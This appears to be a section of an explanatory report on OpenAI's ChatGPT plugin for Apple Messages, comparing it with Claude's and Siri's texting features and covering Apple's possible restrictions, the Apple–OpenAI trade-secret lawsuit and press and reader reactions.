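Independent developers had also built ways for AI models to use Messages. mcp.directory's *Mac Messages* describes a free add-on that lets Claude's desktop app search the message history, even when the search words don't match exactly, and send iMessages and SMS. The add-on does most of what the ChatGPT plugin does, but users have to trust an independent developer with their texts.

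The texting plugin that Glama lists relies on a tool from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw could work with Messages too, but MacStories says this was difficult to set up early on.

Poke, a commercial assistant, is a weaker counterexample to Caswell's claim. People text it as they would a friend, but that alone doesn't give it access to their other conversations.

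### Where ChatGPT was ahead

Search was probably ChatGPT's biggest advantage over Anthropic's extension. If a user asks for every birthday mentioned in their texts, ChatGPT can search the whole history, while Claude, with the four tools Anthropic lists, would have to read one conversation after another and might miss some birthdays. The difference would be much smaller if the user asked what Sarah wrote this morning.

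OpenAI also documented its plugin better. In its guide, OpenAI said the plugin handles iMessage, SMS and RCS, described the confirmation, and explained how to withdraw a chat's approval. Anthropic's directory entry is only a few lines long and includes a warning that Anthropic can't verify that the tools developers offer will work as intended. The same warning appears on its page for Gmail, so it doesn't indicate a particular problem with the iMessage extension.

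ChatGPT was clearly easier to use than Claude Code, but its advantage over Claude's desktop extension is doubtful. With either one, the user installs something from a directory and grants permissions on the Mac. Claude may even be simpler after that because, according to Anthropic's guide, users type the request in an ordinary chat, while ChatGPT users have to switch to Work or Codex. Caswell didn't compare the two on the same messages, so her article can't show which one finds texts more reliably or writes better replies.

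On the iPhone, where OpenAI's Mac-only plugin wasn't available, Claude could draft a text and open it in Messages for the user to check and send, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps*. It couldn't read existing texts there. Caswell was right that Claude users on the iPhone had to send the message themselves, but they didn't have to copy it into Messages.

Her claim would have been accurate if she had written that ChatGPT's way of using Apple Messages was more complete and better documented than Claude's. "No other AI assistant" was wrong because Claude could also read and send texts, and Siri could also send them.

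### What changed by December

On 27 October, OpenAI released plugins for iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar, which made its dinner example easier for iCloud users. The calendar plugin can find, create and change events. The mail plugin can search and read email, manage drafts and send messages. Both can look up iCloud contacts.

This mattered in practice to at least one reviewer. The MacStories writer had moved to Google Calendar, which he didn't like, largely because getting OpenAI's agents to work with iCloud was too much trouble. He installed the calendar plugin immediately. People who use Claude on an iPhone may need an equivalent less there, because Claude can read and edit the phone's calendar with their permission.

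OpenAI also caught up with part of what Claude Code's iMessage plugin offers. Some users can now text a dot, OpenAI's persistent agent, from their phones. MacStories set this up in less than a minute by entering a phone number and a verification code. A dot normally works on a cloud computer, but the user can also give it access to a Mac with the ChatGPT app open. OpenAI hasn't said whether a dot with that access can use the Messages plugin. If it can, someone away from home could ask their dot by text to search the messages on their Mac.

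Apple's release of Siri AI changed the comparison more, because finding an old text or sending a quick reply on a supported Mac no longer requires an outside AI company or Full Disk Access. Siri AI started in English, and Apple added more languages on 26 October. For simple requests about texts, it is now the best first choice for most people who can use it, mainly because of its privacy protections. ChatGPT is still likely to be more useful when a request involves several conversations or needs careful reasoning.

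Anthropic still lists its iMessage extension with the same four tools, but its Gmail connector has changed more. According to Anthropic's instructions, Claude could see only basic details of email attachments in October but can now open files of up to about 12 MB. Claude also now has an Auto mode, in which it can send an email without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval.

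Anthropic admits that the check can miss risky actions, and OpenAI admits the same about the automatic reviewer in "Approve for me". Claude users who want to see every email before it goes out can choose Manual mode or, where available, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

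## How did Apple and the technology industry respond?

Apple does not appear to have commented publicly on the plugin in the week after its release. According to tbreak, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that the plugin raised privacy questions for Apple. Apple didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Press coverage was more wary than enthusiastic, and the most popular reader comments on MacRumors were hostile.

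### What Apple has and hasn't said

Fortune asked Apple whether it had expected AI agents to use existing macOS permissions to read and search Messages, and whether it was considering more safeguards. Apple had not replied when Sataua's article appeared on 26 August. It is unclear whether Apple has answered since or has changed anything in macOS because of the plugin.

Apple probably didn't help develop the plugin, although MacRumors described its involvement as unknown. OpenAI says it used tools that macOS already had, and The Next Web points out that Apple took no part in the announcement and didn't need to cooperate. When Ari Weinstein of OpenAI called the plugin a "native integration with iMessage", he probably meant that ChatGPT can now use Messages directly, without the user having to copy and paste, not that Apple had helped build it.

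Apple does cooperate with OpenAI elsewhere. Under a partnership that began in 2024, Siri and some other Apple features can pass requests to ChatGPT. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* explains that this extension is off by default and that users "will be asked before any of your information is shared". Users don't need a ChatGPT account to use the extension.

Siri asks users before ChatGPT receives any information, while the plugin asks only before it sends a text. People used to Siri's prompt may expect the plugin to ask before ChatGPT receives information too.

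### What could Apple restrict?

According to The Next Web, Apple's only obvious way to block the plugin would be to alter the macOS rules on which apps can open the message history, and many legitimate programs would stop working as a result. This is broadly right, but Apple has several options, and some would do more damage than others. The table lists possibilities, not reported plans.

| What Apple could do | Effect on the plugin | What else it would affect |
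|---|---|---|
| Exclude the Messages database from Full Disk Access | ChatGPT could no longer search old texts in the file | Backup programs, tools for searching or exporting one's own texts, and Claude Code's iMessage plugin |
| Create a separate permission for Messages | ChatGPT could read texts only if the user granted it | Similar tools would need the new permission, and perhaps an update |
| Stop apps from sending texts through AppleScript | ChatGPT would need another way to send, such as pressing the button in Messages | Users' own scripts and other texting tools |
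| Restrict Accessibility | Some of the plugin's functions might fail | Other companies' aids for disabled people, automation apps and Computer Use |
| Revoke the certificate that identifies OpenAI's Mac software | The whole ChatGPT app would probably stop opening | Everyone who uses ChatGPT's Mac app, for any purpose |

A separate permission for Messages looks like the best of these. macOS already has one for Contacts, and a similar one for texts would let people use the plugin without exposing their Mail and Safari history. Anyone who wanted the plugin could still use it, and the other people in a chat would still have no say.

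Restricting Accessibility would be the hardest option for Apple to justify. OpenAI has relied on it since at least November 2024, when ChatGPT's Mac app began reading text from programming tools, including Apple's Xcode. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Mac Now Works With Xcode* (2024), the app did this through the macOS interface for screen readers. Apple has had almost two years to block ChatGPT from using that interface, and the plugin could still use it in August.

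PhoneArena suggested that ChatGPT might be using "an access route or a bug Apple had no idea about". A bug is very unlikely, because Full Disk Access exists to let apps read files such as stored messages. Fortune wanted to know whether Apple had foreseen that an AI company would ask ordinary users for this access to search their texts, and Apple may not have.

There is also a case for Apple leaving things as they are. The messages are on the user's own computer, and people have good reasons to let other software read them, such as keeping a backup or finding an old address. Gizmodo says the issue may seem odd to Windows and Linux users, because desktop apps on those systems routinely add features like this without complaint from the operating system's maker.

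### Beeper Mini

Apple has blocked an outside app from iMessage before. Gizmodo recalls Beeper Mini, an Android app that imitated parts of iMessage after its developer, Beeper, worked out how they functioned. Apple promptly changed its systems so that the app stopped working.

Apple probably couldn't block ChatGPT the way it blocked Beeper Mini. Beeper Mini connected to Apple's messaging service from Android phones, so Apple could change the service to keep it out. The plugin sends texts through Apple's own Messages app, so a text ChatGPT wrote probably reaches Apple's servers in the same form as one the user typed.

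Gizmodo says that Apple's actions against such apps have led people to suspect that it wants to suppress competition. Following Bloomberg, Gizmodo adds that Apple has a business reason to keep OpenAI away from Messages, because Siri AI competes with ChatGPT. That incentive would make any new restriction look suspicious, even if the restriction also protected users, but it doesn't show what Apple intends to do about the plugin.

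### Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI

Much of the coverage mentioned that Apple was suing OpenAI. Apple filed the lawsuit, which is about hardware, 41 days before the plugin came out. None of the reported claims concern the plugin, and there is no evidence that either company's decisions about the plugin were related to the case.

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, as Taha (2026) reported that day in *Apple sues OpenAI over stealing 'trade secrets'*. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) mistakenly gives the month as June. The defendants include OpenAI and two former Apple employees: Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer. Apple says they took confidential information to help OpenAI develop competing devices.

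Apple's complaint (2026) alleges "a pattern of theft" by OpenAI employees who used to work at Apple. One of them, Liu, worked at Apple for eight years before joining OpenAI in January. Apple says he then found a fault in its sign-in system and used it to open confidential hardware files over several weeks.

OpenAI denies this and asked the court on 5 August to dismiss the case. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, OpenAI said Liu's former colleagues had asked him to help them find information they needed for their work. It also said Tan had followed normal industry practice when he interviewed Apple employees. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) adds OpenAI's argument that Apple had neither shown that it owned a protectable trade secret nor plausibly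 alleged that anyone misused one.

MacRumors (2026) reported Apple's response on the day OpenAI released the plugin. Apple argued that, under the precedents of the federal appeals court that covers California, a case should go ahead when each side offers a plausible explanation. The timing may have made the two stories seem more closely related than they are.

Text messages are used in the case as evidence about the employees. In a public reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI (2026) published iMessages between Liu and people at Apple to support its account that he was helping them. OpenAI and the two men also say that Apple's lawsuit depended on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left. That dispute does not involve ChatGPT's access to Messages.

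#### October: a second accusation

In early August, Apple had also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop OpenAI from using the disputed information while the case continued. Judge Edward Davila heard arguments on 14 October and said he was "highly likely" to grant one, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less receptive to Apple's request to inspect every device that held its secrets, which he called a "huge ask".

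Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It told the court that a former Apple employee had joined OpenAI, returned to Apple, and sent more than 100 confidential files about at least one unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. OpenAI also said this person had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. It asked for time to investigate and to bring its own claims if the evidence supported them. Apple said it had found no evidence to support the accusation.

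At the hearing, OpenAI voluntarily agreed not to use the alleged trade secrets while the case continues (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*). It also agreed to collect forensic images, or exact copies, of the contents of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*). The agreement isn't an admission, since OpenAI maintains that it never had or wanted the secrets.

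Two weeks later, the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about how it recruits and how its employees use devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

#### Where the case stands

On 27 November, OpenAI filed counterclaims in Apple's lawsuit, so the companies are now suing each other. According to *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing its trade secrets through the rehired employee and of discouraging suppliers from working on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI also says that Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, then makes it hard to separate work and personal material when they leave, so that it can accuse them of theft.

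Apple denies OpenAI's claims and calls them "a transparent attempt to distract" from Apple's own lawsuit. In a statement quoted by Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026), Apple says the court has already ordered OpenAI to stop using its confidential information. If so, the order came after the voluntary promise of October, but the statement doesn't include the order's terms. Inquisitr, which uses AI tools to produce its stories, gives 19 July 2027 as the trial date for Apple's case.

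OpenAI's request to dismiss the whole lawsuit was still pending in mid-October. It is unclear whether Davila has ruled on it, but the case was still going at the end of November.

These events also help explain a confusing line in The Next Web's August article, which called Apple a company that OpenAI "is reportedly preparing to sue" without mentioning that Apple had already sued OpenAI. The line probably comes from a May Bloomberg report, relayed by MacRumors, that OpenAI was considering legal action because its partnership with Apple over Siri had become strained. OpenAI did bring claims against Apple in November, but the reported claims are about devices, employees and suppliers, not the Siri partnership.

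The outcome of the case is unlikely to affect people who use the plugin. Apple wants to stop OpenAI from using information about unreleased hardware, and an order granting that wouldn't require OpenAI to withdraw a feature that reads texts on a Mac. The case could still damage the companies' relationship enough to make cooperation on Messages less likely.

### How the press received the plugin

Gizmodo predicted in its headline that Apple "probably won't like" the plugin. The article was as sceptical of Apple as of OpenAI. It acknowledged that connecting ChatGPT to iMessage risks prompt injection or another security failure, but gave at least as much space to Apple's commercial motives for objecting.

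The Next Web was more critical of OpenAI. Besides its concern for the other people in a chat, it saw the plugin as part of a pattern that includes a feature that records keystrokes and OpenAI's efforts to get users to connect their bank accounts. It argued that in each case people give up a type of private data for convenience. This fairly describes where OpenAI's products are heading, although users can decline each feature separately.

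The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Lookout, which sells protection against risky apps, told Fortune that its analysis of more than 420 million Android and iOS apps showed AI-related apps gaining more permissions and capabilities over the past year. Its figures cover phones, not Macs, but Anthropic's earlier tools for reading texts fit the same pattern.

PhoneArena criticised OpenAI for releasing the plugin with a known fault in its send confirmation instead of delaying the launch. The fault seems likely only to stop some texts from being sent, in which case OpenAI had much less reason to wait.

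Other outlets were neutral or favourable. Engadget repeated Bloomberg's privacy concerns but noted that the feature is opt-in. tbreak presented the plugin mainly as a convenience, since users no longer have to copy messages into ChatGPT. It also told its readers in the United Arab Emirates that they could use it. Tom's Guide was the most enthusiastic. Even Proton, which warned against the plugin at length, called its appeal "quite clear" because people can find something in an old conversation, or catch up on what they missed, without searching themselves.

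The favourable coverage is right that finding one detail in several years of texts is tedious, and that the plugin could turn it into a single request. But tbreak and Tom's Guide were judging by OpenAI's announcement, as were most of the critics, though the critics' privacy objections don't depend on how well the plugin performs.

### What MacRumors readers thought

The six top-rated comments under MacRumors' article on the launch were all negative. The most popular, which scored 35, was "Yeah that's gonna be a no for me dawg". Another, which scored 27, quoted the Full Disk Access requirement and called it "a hard no". A third commenter compared the plugin to Meta's recent AI app for the Mac, which they had evidently also rejected, and a fourth objected to giving more data to an "evil AI corporation". The other two comments were simply refusals.

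The comment about Full Disk Access is the most informative because it contains a specific objection. A narrower permission from Apple might change that reader's mind, but someone who distrusts AI companies in general would probably still refuse.

These comments aren't a representative sample of ChatGPT users. People choose whether to comment, and some who liked the idea may have installed the plugin without writing anything. The site puts the most popular comments at the top, and readers of an Apple news site may care more about Mac permissions than most ChatGPT users do. The scores can't be added together, since one reader can vote for several comments.
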